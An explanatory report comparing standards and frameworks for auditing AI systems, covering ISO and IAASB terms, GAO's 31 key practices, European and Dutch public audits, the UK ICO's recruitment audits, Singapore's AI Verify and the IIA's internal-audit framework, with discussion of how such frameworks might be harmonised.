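# Standards and frameworks for auditing AI systems, and how far they can be harmonised

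## What is an AI audit, and what does an audit framework specify?

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria by someone independent of the work examined. The auditor reports the result to people who need to rely on it and usually cannot check for themselves, such as a regulator, a customer or a board of directors. An audit framework is a document that sets out what an audit should cover or how an auditor should carry it out. Government audit offices, regulators, standards bodies, legislatures and professional institutes have published so many frameworks that a company selling one AI product in several countries can face several audits of much the same thing.

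*Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) traces AI auditing to finance, safety engineering and social science, and these mixed origins explain some of the confusion around the word "audit". Modern financial auditing dates from 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts. Safety auditors check whether a workplace or an airline follows its own policies and the law. Social scientists use "audit study" for a kind of field experiment. In one, researchers answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés, and those with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a call back. Accountants mostly work with the organisation they examine and aim to reassure, while many audit studies are designed to expose an injustice. People now use "AI audit" for both kinds of work and for much in between.

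### The parts of an audit

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the general reference for auditors of organisations, *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026). It defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of obtaining evidence and judging objectively how far it meets the criteria. Accountants have a parallel vocabulary, set out in *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). As that title suggests, accountants keep the word "audit" for financial statements. An accountant who examines an AI system carries out an "assurance engagement". Assurance is the confidence that the accountant's conclusion gives to people who rely on it.

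| Part of the audit | ISO's term | IAASB's term |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines | Auditor | Practitioner |
| Who answers for the thing examined | Auditee | Responsible party |
| Who asks for the audit | Audit client | Engaging party |
| Who relies on the result | No defined term | Intended users |
| What the auditor examines | Audit scope (its extent and boundaries) | Underlying subject matter |
| Requirements to judge against | Audit criteria | Criteria |
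| What the auditor goes on | Audit evidence | Evidence |
| The result | Audit conclusion | Assurance conclusion |

A New York City law of 2021, for example, requires an independent "bias audit" of automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. The auditor is an outside firm, and the auditee is the company whose tool is audited. Job applicants and the city rely on the result. The law sets the criteria, which concern how the company has tested for disparate impact, meaning worse outcomes for one group than another. The evidence may include test reports and interviews with staff.

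In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) drew on their experience of performing these audits to work out what makes criteria usable. An auditor must be able to form an unambiguous opinion on each criterion from evidence they can obtain. "The vendor compared selection rates for men and women within the past year" meets this requirement, though it may not be a good measure of fairness, while "The tool should be fair" does not.

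An auditor can test the system itself, which Lam and colleagues call direct assessment, or judge how well the company has tested it, which is indirect verification. Lam and colleagues prefer verification, partly because it is cheaper where a company already has a capable internal team and partly because auditors who run the tests end up judging their own work. They concede that direct assessment protects better against rubber-stamping. This seems a serious weakness of verification when a company has a strong motive to make its system look good.

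ISO wrote its guidance mainly for audits that organisations make of themselves and their suppliers, where the client is usually also the reader. The gap in ISO's column also matters because an AI audit for the public's benefit is meant for people who did not commission it and may never see it. Lam and colleagues make at least partial publication a condition of a proper audit, but observe that most AI auditors publish neither their results nor their procedures, often because the client's contract forbids it.

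### Evaluations, impact assessments, certificates and inspections

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or the organisations operating them, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. An auditor may do both. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes tests, which produce evidence of behaviour, from audits, which determine whether that evidence supports a defined claim, within a stated scope and with stated limitations. For example, if a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests in a test, an auditor would want to know whether the developer tested the version it now sells, who chose the requests, and whether 98% meets the threshold in the developer's own policy.

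Many outside tests of AI models fall short of assurance. A firm that runs a list of checks agreed with the developer and reports the results without drawing a conclusion is doing something close to what accountants call agreed-upon procedures. The IAASB expressly excludes such work from assurance. The results may be sound, but readers have to draw their own conclusions from them.

Impact assessments differ from audits in their output. According to Lam and colleagues, an impact assessment produces something open-ended, such as a ranked list of possible harms, and the organisation usually makes it for its own use. An audit has to reach an outcome that others can act on. An organisation can use an impact assessment to decide what to worry about, and an auditor can later check whether it did the assessment properly.

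Certification is a written statement by an outside body that specified requirements are met. It may follow an audit, but many audits produce only a report. The report is normally more informative than a certificate, since it can record what the auditor examined and what remained doubtful.

Inspection is the hardest to distinguish from an audit. An inspector typically acts under legal powers and examines the condition of a particular site or product. Lam and colleagues count the US Food and Drug Administration's inspections as a form of external audit, and ISO puts statutory and regulatory audits in the same class as certification audits. Inspectors differ from auditors mostly in their authority to enter a site and demand answers, so a regulator's examination of an AI system can reasonably be called either an inspection or an audit.

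### Who audits, and how much assurance the result gives

ISO classifies audits by the auditor's relationship to the organisation being audited. In a first-party, or internal, audit, the organisation audits itself or hires someone to do so on its behalf. Second-party and third-party audits are external. A customer or another party with an interest in the organisation conducts a second-party audit, while an independent body, such as a certifier or a regulator, conducts a third-party audit.

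An internal auditor can be independent of the team that built a system but never fully independent of the employer, so Lam and colleagues treat internal audits as self-assessment. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that the public does not regard internal audits as credible, partly because companies conduct them in different ways and rarely share the results. However, internal auditors can examine code and training data before release, while an external auditor who arrives after deployment may find a fault that has already done harm. External auditors are also often paid by the company they examine. Lam and colleagues accept this, as is usual in financial auditing, provided there are strict safeguards against conflicts of interest.

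Much published work called auditing would not qualify as external. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI built into larger systems, found that most lacked an external, independent auditor. More than half of the documents named no explicit auditor role, and the criteria varied widely. The review covers only one part of the field, but its findings are reason enough to ask who conducted an audit, and against what criteria, when a company announces that its AI has passed one.

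Independent auditors can differ in how much work they do before reaching a conclusion. IAASB recognises two levels of assurance and defines both through engagement risk, the risk that the accountant reaches an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the accountant reduces that risk to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, for example that the company reviewed every model before release, as its policy requires. For limited assurance, the accountant does less work, accepts more risk and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests a material error. A reader who does not know how little the accountant may have checked can mistake "Nothing came to our attention" for a finding that nothing is wrong. IAASB puts no percentage on either level, and it allows limited assurance to vary widely as long as it raises users'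 confidence by an amount "clearly more than inconsequential".

Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels for frontier companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models. As the level rises, the auditor sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's own claims. At the highest level, the auditor can rule out material deception. They judge the two highest levels infeasible for now. Their scale does not convert into the accountants' one because, as the level rises, the audit not only becomes deeper but also shifts its focus from a particular system to the whole company.

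### What the auditor examines

An auditor may examine an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes it uses to direct an area of its work. For AI, auditors usually assess this system against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. An auditor might ask who in the company can stop a release, then look for a record that this person considered doing so.

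An audit can instead examine a particular AI system. New York's bias audit, for example, covers one hiring tool and does not assess how the vendor runs the rest of its business.

The auditor can instead examine the effects of a system's use. The best-known example is an investigation by ProPublica, an American news organisation, into COMPAS, software used in the US justice system to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Verma and colleagues recount that ProPublica found bias against defendants of colour. Lam and colleagues would not call this an audit, because outsiders without formal access to a system cannot examine it fully. But a formal audit can also examine effects. Guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, quoted by Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe (2025) in *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms*, call for auditors to inspect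 a system in its actual setting, with the data it uses there and the people it affects.

A good result on one of these subjects is weak evidence of a good result on the others. A company can follow an orderly review process and still approve a biased tool, and a tool that passes every test can still do harm when staff use it for an untested purpose. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. Mökander found that researchers who study AI systems seldom talk to those who study the organisations behind them. He wanted auditors to combine the two approaches and to follow the effects on users and society over time.

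### Criteria and procedure

An auditor needs criteria to judge against and a procedure to follow. "The company must test for bias before release" is a criterion. A procedure sets out how to define the scope, gather evidence, handle a dispute with the auditee and word the report. Many documents called audit frameworks contain only criteria or only a procedure.

ISO's auditing guidelines set out a procedure but no criteria. ISO intends auditors to use them with whatever requirements apply, whether they come from management system standards, the organisation's own policies, or the law. Nothing in the method is specific to AI, and an auditor could also use it to audit a factory's environmental management. In the 2018 edition, ISO removed an annex on the competence needed for particular disciplines because the disciplines had become too numerous to cover. IAASB's standard is equally general.

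The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology contains detailed provisions on identifying and measuring risks, and Brand and colleagues think it could be described as a form of audit. But it is mainly for organisations managing their own risks, and an outside auditor would have to supply most of the method. Brand and colleagues found that even an AI audit guide from the UK's Information Commissioner, which outlined the practical steps, lacked detail on how to audit an AI system.

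The split has practical causes. Legislators write duties for the companies that build or use AI and tend to leave the checking to others. Lam and colleagues found that most proposed policies gave little guidance on auditors' qualifications or quality control, and that regulators had largely not addressed standard procedures. Professional auditors, by contrast, may examine payroll one month and data security the next, so they want a method that works across subjects. Criteria also depend on place and purpose far more than procedures do. New York's rules on hiring tools don't help an auditor assess a medical device in Germany, but the auditor would read documents and interview staff in much the same way for both.

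Lam and colleagues try to combine a fixed procedure with criteria taken from whichever law or standard applies. In their "criterion audit", the auditor scopes the system, collects the company's documents, verifies the evidence, publishes a report and issues a certificate, in that order. For New York, they had to derive the criteria themselves from the text of the law, which suggests that a legislature can require an audit without fully specifying its criteria.

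An audit framework needs to specify both criteria and a procedure. Two competent auditors who use the same criteria but no common procedure may gather different evidence and disagree about the same company. If the criteria are poor, an auditor with an excellent procedure can correctly conclude that a company follows a worthless policy.

### A short history, and what harmonisation could mean

AI audit frameworks have accumulated over about nine years. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the professional body for auditors who work inside organisations, published one in 2017. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, followed in 2021, and ISO/IEC 42001 appeared in 2023. The EU's AI Act took effect in August 2024 and requires a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that a product meets specified requirements, before a high-risk system goes on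 the market. Brand and colleagues (2025) still found no unified global approach. In 2026 attention moved to frontier developers. *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) described a bill requiring annual independent audits of these developers' safety practices. The governor signed it on 6 July, according to *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (PYMNTS, 2026). In September six companies signed a White House pact centred on independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, presented the pact as a continuation of self-regulation. The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that it sets no date for finishing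 the work.

Harmonising audit frameworks can mean different things. One is merging their requirements. A company matches up similar requirements from several frameworks in a table, called a crosswalk, and then writes a single control (a measure taken to meet a requirement or reduce a risk) that satisfies them all. For example, if one framework requires a bias test before release and another requires one every year, a company can meet both requirements by testing before release and annually afterwards.

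Another is sharing a procedure. The requirements stay separate, but auditors plan, collect evidence and report in the same way whichever set they use. ISO already provides for a "combined audit", in which auditors examine two or more management systems at one organisation together, so staff can answer questions once instead of separately for each system.

The most ambitious form is accepting one another's audit results, which is called mutual recognition when authorities do it by formal agreement. A regulator accepts an audit made under another country's system, so the company doesn't need a second one. The regulator has to trust the foreign auditor's competence and independence. ISO sets out its principles of auditing partly so that auditors working separately will reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances, and a regulator that accepts a foreign report is relying on them to do so.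 The two countries' requirements don't have to match, since an auditor in one country can test a product against the other's rules. Even if they match perfectly, neither regulator is obliged to accept the other country's audits.

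## How do government audit offices and regulators audit AI?

Most countries have a national audit office, or supreme audit institution, which examines how the government runs its programmes and reports to the legislature. When a ministry uses AI to award benefits or select tax returns for inspection, the audit office can examine the system like any other part of the ministry's work, though it can usually only recommend changes. A regulator checks whether companies, as well as public bodies, comply with a law that it can enforce.

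### The GAO framework

*Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), sets out one of the most detailed methods, for both managers who run AI systems and the auditors who examine them. It groups 31 "key practices" under four principles and lists questions to consider and audit procedures for each practice.

| Principle | Aim | Key practices | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
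| Governance | Clear processes for managing and overseeing AI | 9 (6 for the organisation, 3 for the system) | Define who has authority over the system |
| Data | Reliable and representative data | 8 (5 on data for development, 3 on data in operation) | Assess the reliability of training data |
| Performance | Results that fit the programme's objectives | 9 (4 for components, 5 for the whole system) | Set procedures for human supervision |
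| Monitoring | Reliability and relevance over time | 5 (3 on continuous monitoring, 2 on continued or wider use) | Set an acceptable range of drift |

The governance practices cover the organisation and the individual system separately. An agency might have sensible rules on AI but ignore them for one project, and an auditor who read only the rules would miss this. For performance, GAO asks agencies to test each component and then the whole system.

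Drift, in the last row, takes two forms. Data drift is a change in the data a system receives, compared with its training data. Model drift is a change in the relationship between the inputs and the predictions. An expert consulted by GAO said, as an example, that a system trained on traffic patterns from 2019 might have been little use in 2020, when the pandemic reduced traffic.

Practice 2.2, on the reliability of training data, shows how an auditor gets from a question to evidence. GAO lists four questions: how accurate, complete and valid the data are, how well they represent the people the system serves, how the agency makes sure they are adequate and relevant without being excessive, and what it has done to correct problems.

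Suppose an agency has trained a model on past benefit claims to pick out new ones for a manual check. The auditor first collects the agency's own assessment of the data, records of where the data came from, a log of corrections and a sample of the training records. The auditor then looks for missing fields in the sample and checks whether recorded incomes match claimants' actual ones. The auditor also considers whether the data are valid. If the agency trained the model on rejected claims, for example, a rejection may show only that an official thought the claim was wrong. GAO's procedures include a statistical analysis of the sample, so that the auditor doesn't just accept the agency's assessment. Finally, the auditor interviews the people who manage the data, along with lawyers, social scientists and civil liberties advocates.

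The other 30 practices follow the same sequence of collecting, reviewing and interviewing. GAO derived this sequence from the types of evidence in US government auditing standards, under which auditors use documents to verify or challenge what people tell them. The procedure is thorough, but it doesn't determine whether a system is acceptable. For example, if rural residents make up 20% of claimants and 5% of the training data, an auditor who follows the procedure should find the gap, but the framework sets no threshold for how large a gap is acceptable.

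Auditors can find it harder to get evidence than to analyse it. Experts at GAO's forum warned that vendors may refuse to show their source code, and that training data such as medical records may be too private to release. GAO therefore advises agencies to provide for access to data and models in their contracts. Canada's government already reserves the right to examine and test proprietary software when an audit requires it. Even with full access, reading the code may be a poor use of an auditor's time, as one expert thought it could take up to five years.

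#### How GAO chose the practices

GAO drew on a two-day forum with 23 experts in September 2020, 34 interviews and 68 publications. Its staff listed practices and kept those that at least two independent sources described as important for implementing an AI system. They also considered each practice's relevance to federal standards on auditing and internal control, and used their professional judgement.

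The two-source rule kept out ideas that only one expert favoured, but it is a low bar with so many sources. Meeting it shows only that sources agree a practice matters, which is weaker evidence than a finding that agencies with the practice have fewer failures. GAO describes the practices as independently validated, but the outside experts who checked the draft were the forum participants, who had helped to supply the practices.

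The literature search ended in the summer of 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, and some of the procedures are now awkward to apply. For example, an agency that buys access to a general-purpose model can rarely obtain samples of the training data, so an auditor would struggle to complete practice 2.2 as written.

#### How GAO has used it since

GAO has applied the framework in its own audits. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined how the Department of Homeland Security used AI for cybersecurity. The department's public inventory listed two such systems, but GAO found that one was not AI. For the system GAO assessed, the department fell short on practice 2.2 because it had not ensured that the development data were reliable.

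In another audit, GAO found that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had not finished documenting the AI models it was piloting to select tax returns for examination. The gaps included the models' key components and technical specifications. FedScoop reported that GAO pointed to the framework's emphasis on documentation.

Basic record-keeping remains a problem. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) reported that the IRS's inventory of AI applications was incomplete and that staff cuts had left the agency without enough skilled people to support or develop AI tools. An incomplete inventory seriously limits auditors, who can't choose to examine a system they don't know exists.

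GAO appears not to have revised the framework. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), its testimony on federal use of AI, restated the same four principles. GAO has since recommended the framework to the Department of Veterans Affairs in a report that also discusses generative AI.

### The joint paper by five European audit offices

The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK published a more technical guide in 2020 and updated it in 2023. The German office's notice, *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, calls it the first internationally agreed white paper on auditing machine learning algorithms in public administration. The five offices wrote it because public auditors had little guidance on the subject, according to INTOSAI Journal's *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*. They based it on scientific research, pilot audits and earlier audits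 of ordinary software projects.

The AI Standards Hub's *Auditing machine learning algorithms* centres on an audit catalogue, which suggests audit topics according to risk, along with methods for testing them. An Excel tool guides the auditor through the catalogue. The reader needs some knowledge of quantitative methods but no expertise in machine learning.

GAO borrowed several technical points from the paper. One concerns overfitting, which occurs when a model learns the peculiarities of its training data and then performs worse on new cases. Developers can miss this if they test the model on records they also used to train it, because the score will be misleadingly high. An auditor should therefore check how the developers separated the training data from the test data.

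Auditors should also measure accuracy for each demographic group, as well as overall. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time. If it is right 95% of the time for a group that makes up four-fifths of the population, it is right only 70% of the time for everyone else. The overall figure hides a sixfold difference in error rates, 5% against 30%.

The joint paper was partly preparation for work that audit offices expected to do later. The UK's National Audit Office remarked in *How to audit artificial intelligence models* that its auditors were not coming across many machine-learning models in government decision-making. Norway's audit office, Riksrevisjonen, has since combined questions from the joint paper and the Dutch framework in its *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*. One question is whether an agency reassesses the risks of its algorithm at fixed intervals.

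### The Dutch framework and the audit of nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, the country's audit office, developed its own framework alongside the joint work. It had a particular reason to look at government algorithms, because judges had ruled in February 2020 that the law behind SyRI, a Dutch fraud-detection system, infringed citizens' privacy (*Understanding algorithms*, full report).

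The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) sets out a framework for examining five subjects: governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT controls and ethics. It ties its questions to specific risks. According to the summary published by the EUROSAI IT Working Group, a group of European audit offices, the seriousness of a risk depends partly on the technique and the quality of the data, and partly on the algorithm's effect on citizens. The auditors also recommended turning the framework into practical quality requirements for algorithms.

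INTOSAI Journal's *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government* points out that the Dutch framework covers simple rule-based systems as well as machine learning. This is sensible for government work because a fixed rule that wrongly stops someone's pension does as much harm as a neural network that makes the same mistake.

A year later the auditors applied the framework to nine algorithms, each from a different government organisation. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), they chose algorithms in current use that had a large effect on citizens or businesses and a high risk of irresponsible use. They also wanted a mix of policy areas and types of algorithm. The court's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that three of the nine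 met all the basic requirements.

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Central Office for Motor Vehicle Driver Testing | Decides whether someone is medically fit to drive | Met all requirements |
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matches traffic fines to vehicle registrations | Met all requirements |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checks the regularity of benefit payments | Met all requirements |
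| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | Failed on several counts, including no check for bias |
| Directorate-General for Migration | Checks whether a foreign national is already registered | Failed on several counts, including unclear responsibilities with its contractor |
| National Office for Identity Data | Assesses the quality of passport photographs | Failed on several counts, including no way to verify the algorithm's assessments independently |
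| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Helps decide on COVID-19 support for businesses | Weak IT controls |
| Benefits department of the tax administration | Helps award housing benefit | Weak IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Weak IT controls |

The auditors deliberately looked for risky algorithms, so these results don't mean that two-thirds of Dutch government algorithms are defective. The failures also vary widely, from a pension system with poor access controls to a crime-forecasting system that nobody had checked for bias.

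Most of the faults had little to do with AI itself. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data, and two had outsourced an algorithm without agreeing who was responsible for what. An ordinary IT auditor could have found these faults. Those at the identity office were closer to what people usually fear from AI. Unless the office can check how the algorithm judges photographs, it can't tell whether the algorithm rejects some groups' photographs more often.

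The auditors did not assume that switching an algorithm off was safe. The Social Insurance Bank had stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, which left its staff with more manual work and fewer warnings of possible misuse.

The responsible state secretary acted on the findings immediately. The auditors found the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" and asked the minister to make both organisations address the risks. The police eventually gave up the crime-forecasting system, as NL Times reported in February 2026, but there is no evidence that the audit was the reason.

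In a survey for the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems, of which 167 were experimental. The organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the systems. Only 5% of the systems appeared in the government's public algorithm register. The court also concluded that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. That is a reason for outside auditors to check the classification before they use it to decide what to examine.

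### The UK Information Commissioner

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) audits AI under data protection law, which already sets the criteria. Anyone who processes personal data must do so fairly, keep the data accurate, collect no more than necessary and tell people how they will use it. An organisation that uses AI to rank job applicants has the same duties as one that keeps CVs in a filing cabinet. The ICO explained how these duties apply to AI in its 2020 guidance on AI and data protection, which includes an audit methodology.

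The ICO can compel an organisation to undergo an audit, but it carried out the audits for *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) by consent. Its auditors examined companies that develop or provide AI tools for finding, screening and selecting job candidates. The audits ran from August 2023 to May 2024 and produced 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes, according to Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Audit of AI Recruitment Tools*. They excluded generative AI and tools that process biometric data, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO Audit on AI Recruitment Tools*.

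A&O Shearman's *UK ICO makes recommendations on AI in recruitment* reports that the auditors found many providers monitored accuracy and bias and acted to correct problems, but some had not tested accuracy properly. Some tools guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity from their names, and some let recruiters filter candidates in ways that could lead to discrimination. BCLP's *AI Tools in Recruitment* (2024) gives both as examples of unfair processing. Some companies also collected personal data they didn't need.

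The finding about names points to a conflict between auditing for bias and auditing for data protection. A company can't measure whether its tool treats women or ethnic minorities worse unless it knows who belongs to those groups. Experts at GAO's forum complained that some organisations avoid collecting this information because they fear liability. A bias auditor may therefore criticise a company for lacking the data, while a data protection auditor may criticise it for guessing the data. Asking candidates directly, and letting them decline, would partly satisfy both.

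All the companies accepted or partly accepted every recommendation, according to the ICO (2024). That is encouraging, but accepting a recommendation is easier than carrying it out, and companies that consent to an audit may be more cooperative than the rest of the industry. The ICO also published common findings and good practice, which can help an employer decide what to ask a supplier but are little help in judging a particular product.

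Data protection law also covers only some of the harm an algorithm can do. The ICO and three other UK regulators considered a broader approach in *Auditing algorithms*, a paper from their joint Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). They described the paper as a basis for discussion, not policy.

### Singapore's AI Verify

AI Verify is a voluntary testing framework with a software toolkit. Singapore's government launched it in 2022 and released the software as open source the following year. The framework covers 11 principles, including fairness, robustness and accountability, and combines technical tests with process checks.

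For the technical tests, a company runs the software on its own model and data. A fairness test compares error rates between groups. A robustness test alters the inputs, for example by blurring images, and measures how much performance falls. An explainability test estimates which inputs most influenced a result. The company then completes the process checks, which cover what the software can't measure. It answers questions about how it manages the system and points to documents as evidence, such as a record of who approved the release. The process checks matter because a company whose model passes the fairness test today may have no plan to repeat the test next year.

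AI Verify is self-assessment under the usual definition, unless someone independent carries out or reviews the work. Singapore's authorities set no ethical standard that a system must meet and do not guarantee that a tested system is free from risk or bias. A customer who receives a report learns what the company measured and must decide whether the result is good enough. The original tests were for models that classify things or predict numbers, so Singapore later added a separate toolkit, Project Moonshot, for large language models. It has also published crosswalks from AI Verify to other frameworks.

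### Guidance from INTOSAI

The International Organization of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI) could in principle give national audit offices a common method for auditing AI, but in 2025 and 2026 its members gave more attention to other matters. Du's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Techniques in Auditing* describes how delegates at INTOSAI's 2025 congress discussed the ways auditors can use AI in their own work. INTOSAI's IT audit group adopted a work plan for 2026 to 2028 that puts cybersecurity audits and remote audits first, according to Daily Excelsior's *INTOSAI adopts cybersecurity, remote audits work plan for 2026-28*. The group had recently issued guidance on auditing information security and developed detailed materials for its IT audit handbook. Both are useful for the kind of access problems the Dutch auditors found, but neither is a method for auditing AI.

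The INTOSAI Development Initiative (IDI) offers more practical help to audit offices, especially in developing countries. It ran a technology programme from 2022 to 2025 and then reorganised it around AI (IDI, *Audit Tech & AI*). The programme covers both auditors' use of AI and the audit of government AI. In its *AI and Tech in Audit Challenge 2026 Announcement* (2026), IDI invited audit offices and partners to develop new tools together.

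Twelve European audit offices, including those of France, Italy and Poland, took part in a parallel audit, working at the same time to examine how well governments had prepared for AI. The State Comptroller of Israel (2026), whose office coordinated the work, announced the final consolidated report in March. EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) describes governments moving from pilot projects to full-scale use. An audit of preparedness can reveal missing laws or unclear responsibilities, but it does not replace testing the systems themselves.

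### Can auditors work without pass marks?

Much of this guidance consists of questions, and it can fairly be criticised for not setting a standard. GAO's auditors ask, for example, to what extent an agency has "identified and mitigated potential bias" in its data, and almost any agency can describe something it has done. GAO acknowledges that its framework does not specify exact criteria or an acceptable level of performance. INTOSAI Journal's *GAO Publishes Groundbreaking Framework for AI Accountability* therefore overstates what the framework does when it describes it as establishing a benchmark for safety, fairness and effectiveness.

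The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* points out that a law or policy may use the word "audit" for anything from a self-assessment to a rigorous independent review. This vagueness makes it easier to present a weak examination as proof that an AI system is sound.

Public auditors can argue that they are supposed to take their criteria from other sources, not set them. If GAO chose a maximum error rate for a benefits system, it would be making a policy decision that belongs to Congress or the agency. Experts at its forum suggested drawing criteria from the agency's own controls and objectives, existing law, and established standards in related areas such as cybersecurity. GAO has since compiled the AI requirements in federal laws, executive orders and guidance as of July 2025, which auditors can use. A single pass mark would also make little sense across different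 uses, because an error rate that is tolerable for matching fines to number plates may be unacceptable for deciding who is fit to drive.

Under GAO's framework, agencies should also set their own pass marks by defining precise performance measures and deciding how much drift is acceptable. The auditor then checks whether they have done so and whether their choices suit the system's purpose and risks. An agency with no target therefore gets an adverse finding, and one with a very lenient target has to defend it.

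This reply works well where the law or the programme's aims are specific, but it is much weaker on fairness. Forum participants said that the meaning of fairness could vary with a programme's purpose, and that existing standards might not give enough detail on social and ethical issues. An auditor may then have little to rely on except the agency's own view of what is fair.

The Dutch audit suggests that a common minimum is possible, at least for controls. Auditors can answer yes or no when asked whether an organisation knows who has access to its system, or whether it has checked for bias. They will find it harder to agree on how much bias is too much. The Dutch police failed the audit because they had not checked for bias. If they had checked and found that their forecasts were less accurate for some neighbourhoods, the auditors would have needed another criterion to decide whether the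 difference was acceptable.

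## How do internal auditors, IT auditors and accountants examine AI?

Three professions examine AI in companies, and all three had established methods before AI arrived. Internal auditors work for the company and report to its board. IT auditors specialise in computer systems and may work inside a company or for an outside firm. Accountants work for an outside firm and give a formal conclusion that customers, investors or regulators can rely on.

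### The Institute of Internal Auditors' framework

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) introduced its framework in *Artificial Intelligence – Considerations for the Profession of Internal Auditing* (2017), the first of three papers. The framework had six components, all set within an organisation's AI strategy. By the third paper, in 2018, the IIA had rearranged them into three components and seven elements.

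| Component | Elements | Example of the auditor's work |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Cyber resilience; AI competencies | Check how ready the organisation is for a cyberattack |
| Governance | Data architecture and infrastructure; data quality; measuring performance | Stress-test the AI under extreme scenarios, as banks do with their finances |
| Human factor | Ethics; the black box | Interview the people responsible for the AI's results to see whether they can explain how it works |

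The IIA offered its procedures as examples to adapt, and some were limited. To check for bias, an auditor would compare the AI's actual results with the intended ones and, if they differed, ask whether bias was the cause. This check would miss the bias in a hiring tool that was meant to copy a company's biased past decisions and did so perfectly.

The IIA's *IIA Launches an AI Knowledge Center* introduced a revised framework in December 2023, and the institute updated it the following September. The IIA (2024) lists fuller treatment of generative AI and closer links to risk management and board oversight among the changes. The revision also reorganised the framework, previously arranged by topic, into three domains based on who does the work: governance, management and internal audit.

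#### How the work is divided

The domains follow the IIA's Three Lines Model, a scheme for dividing responsibility for risk. Suppose an insurer introduces a chatbot that tells customers what their policies cover. The first line is the team that runs the chatbot, tests its answers and controls who can change the data. Risk and compliance staff are the second line, and they might ask whether the team tested the questions where a wrong answer would cost a customer the most. Internal auditors, the third line, check independently that both groups did their work. The board oversees all three lines and relies heavily on the auditors to learn how well they work.

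The IIA's *Framework de Auditoria de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), the Portuguese edition of the revision, gives practical advice on controls. A database's administrators should not be able to modify the algorithms that process its data. Contracts with AI suppliers should include a right to audit, and the organisation should obtain the supplier's SOC report, an independent assessor's report on the supplier's controls. SOC reports typically cover matters such as security and confidentiality, so a clean one is little evidence that the supplier's model is accurate or fair.

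When nobody can fully explain how a system works, the IIA recommends that the auditor record what information is missing, keep the board informed of the possible consequences, and suggest ways to reduce the risk. In its example, a supplier won't describe its training data, the AI then produces biased results, and the organisation moves to a more open supplier. This advice is sensible, but it treats the black box as a risk to report and doesn't help the auditor judge the model. The IIA accepts that internal auditors may never know all the inner workings of an AI system, and wants them to concentrate on how the organisation keeps the inputs accurate and checks the outputs.

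#### Advising and auditing

The IIA also wants internal auditors to give advice. Its 2023 series *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* urged them to take an active role in AI projects from the start without taking responsibility for implementation. The revised framework suggests that internal audit could join the team leading the organisation's AI work, provided this does not compromise its independence.

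It is hard for auditors to advise managers without taking on responsibility for their decisions. For example, an auditor may explain what makes a good measure of accuracy but must not choose the measure. If the managers follow the advice and the measure turns out badly, the auditor may be slow to criticise it a year later. A large audit department can give the later audit to someone else, but a department of two people will struggle to do so and may need an outside reviewer.

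#### How much assurance can internal audit give?

The IIA is inconsistent about how much assurance internal audit can give on AI. Its revised framework states that AI is so complex and changes so quickly that internal audit will probably be able to give only limited assurance, but the IIA's web page for the framework states that it emphasises reasonable assurance.

Part of the trouble is that internal auditors and accountants use "reasonable assurance" differently. In the framework, it means a high probability that controls will reduce the risks, while accountants use it for the depth of their own work and the strength of their conclusion. A board member who has read accountants' reports could therefore take an internal auditor's "reasonable assurance" to mean more than it does, so internal auditors would do better to describe what they checked.

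#### The checklist and the 2026 questionnaires

The revised framework ends with a checklist, which the IIA presents as a quick start. Many items are easy to settle, such as whether the organisation has an acceptable-use policy for AI. Others are harder, such as the one under which the auditor must verify how the organisation tests its AI to make sure it is free from bias, because the checklist gives no measure or threshold for bias.

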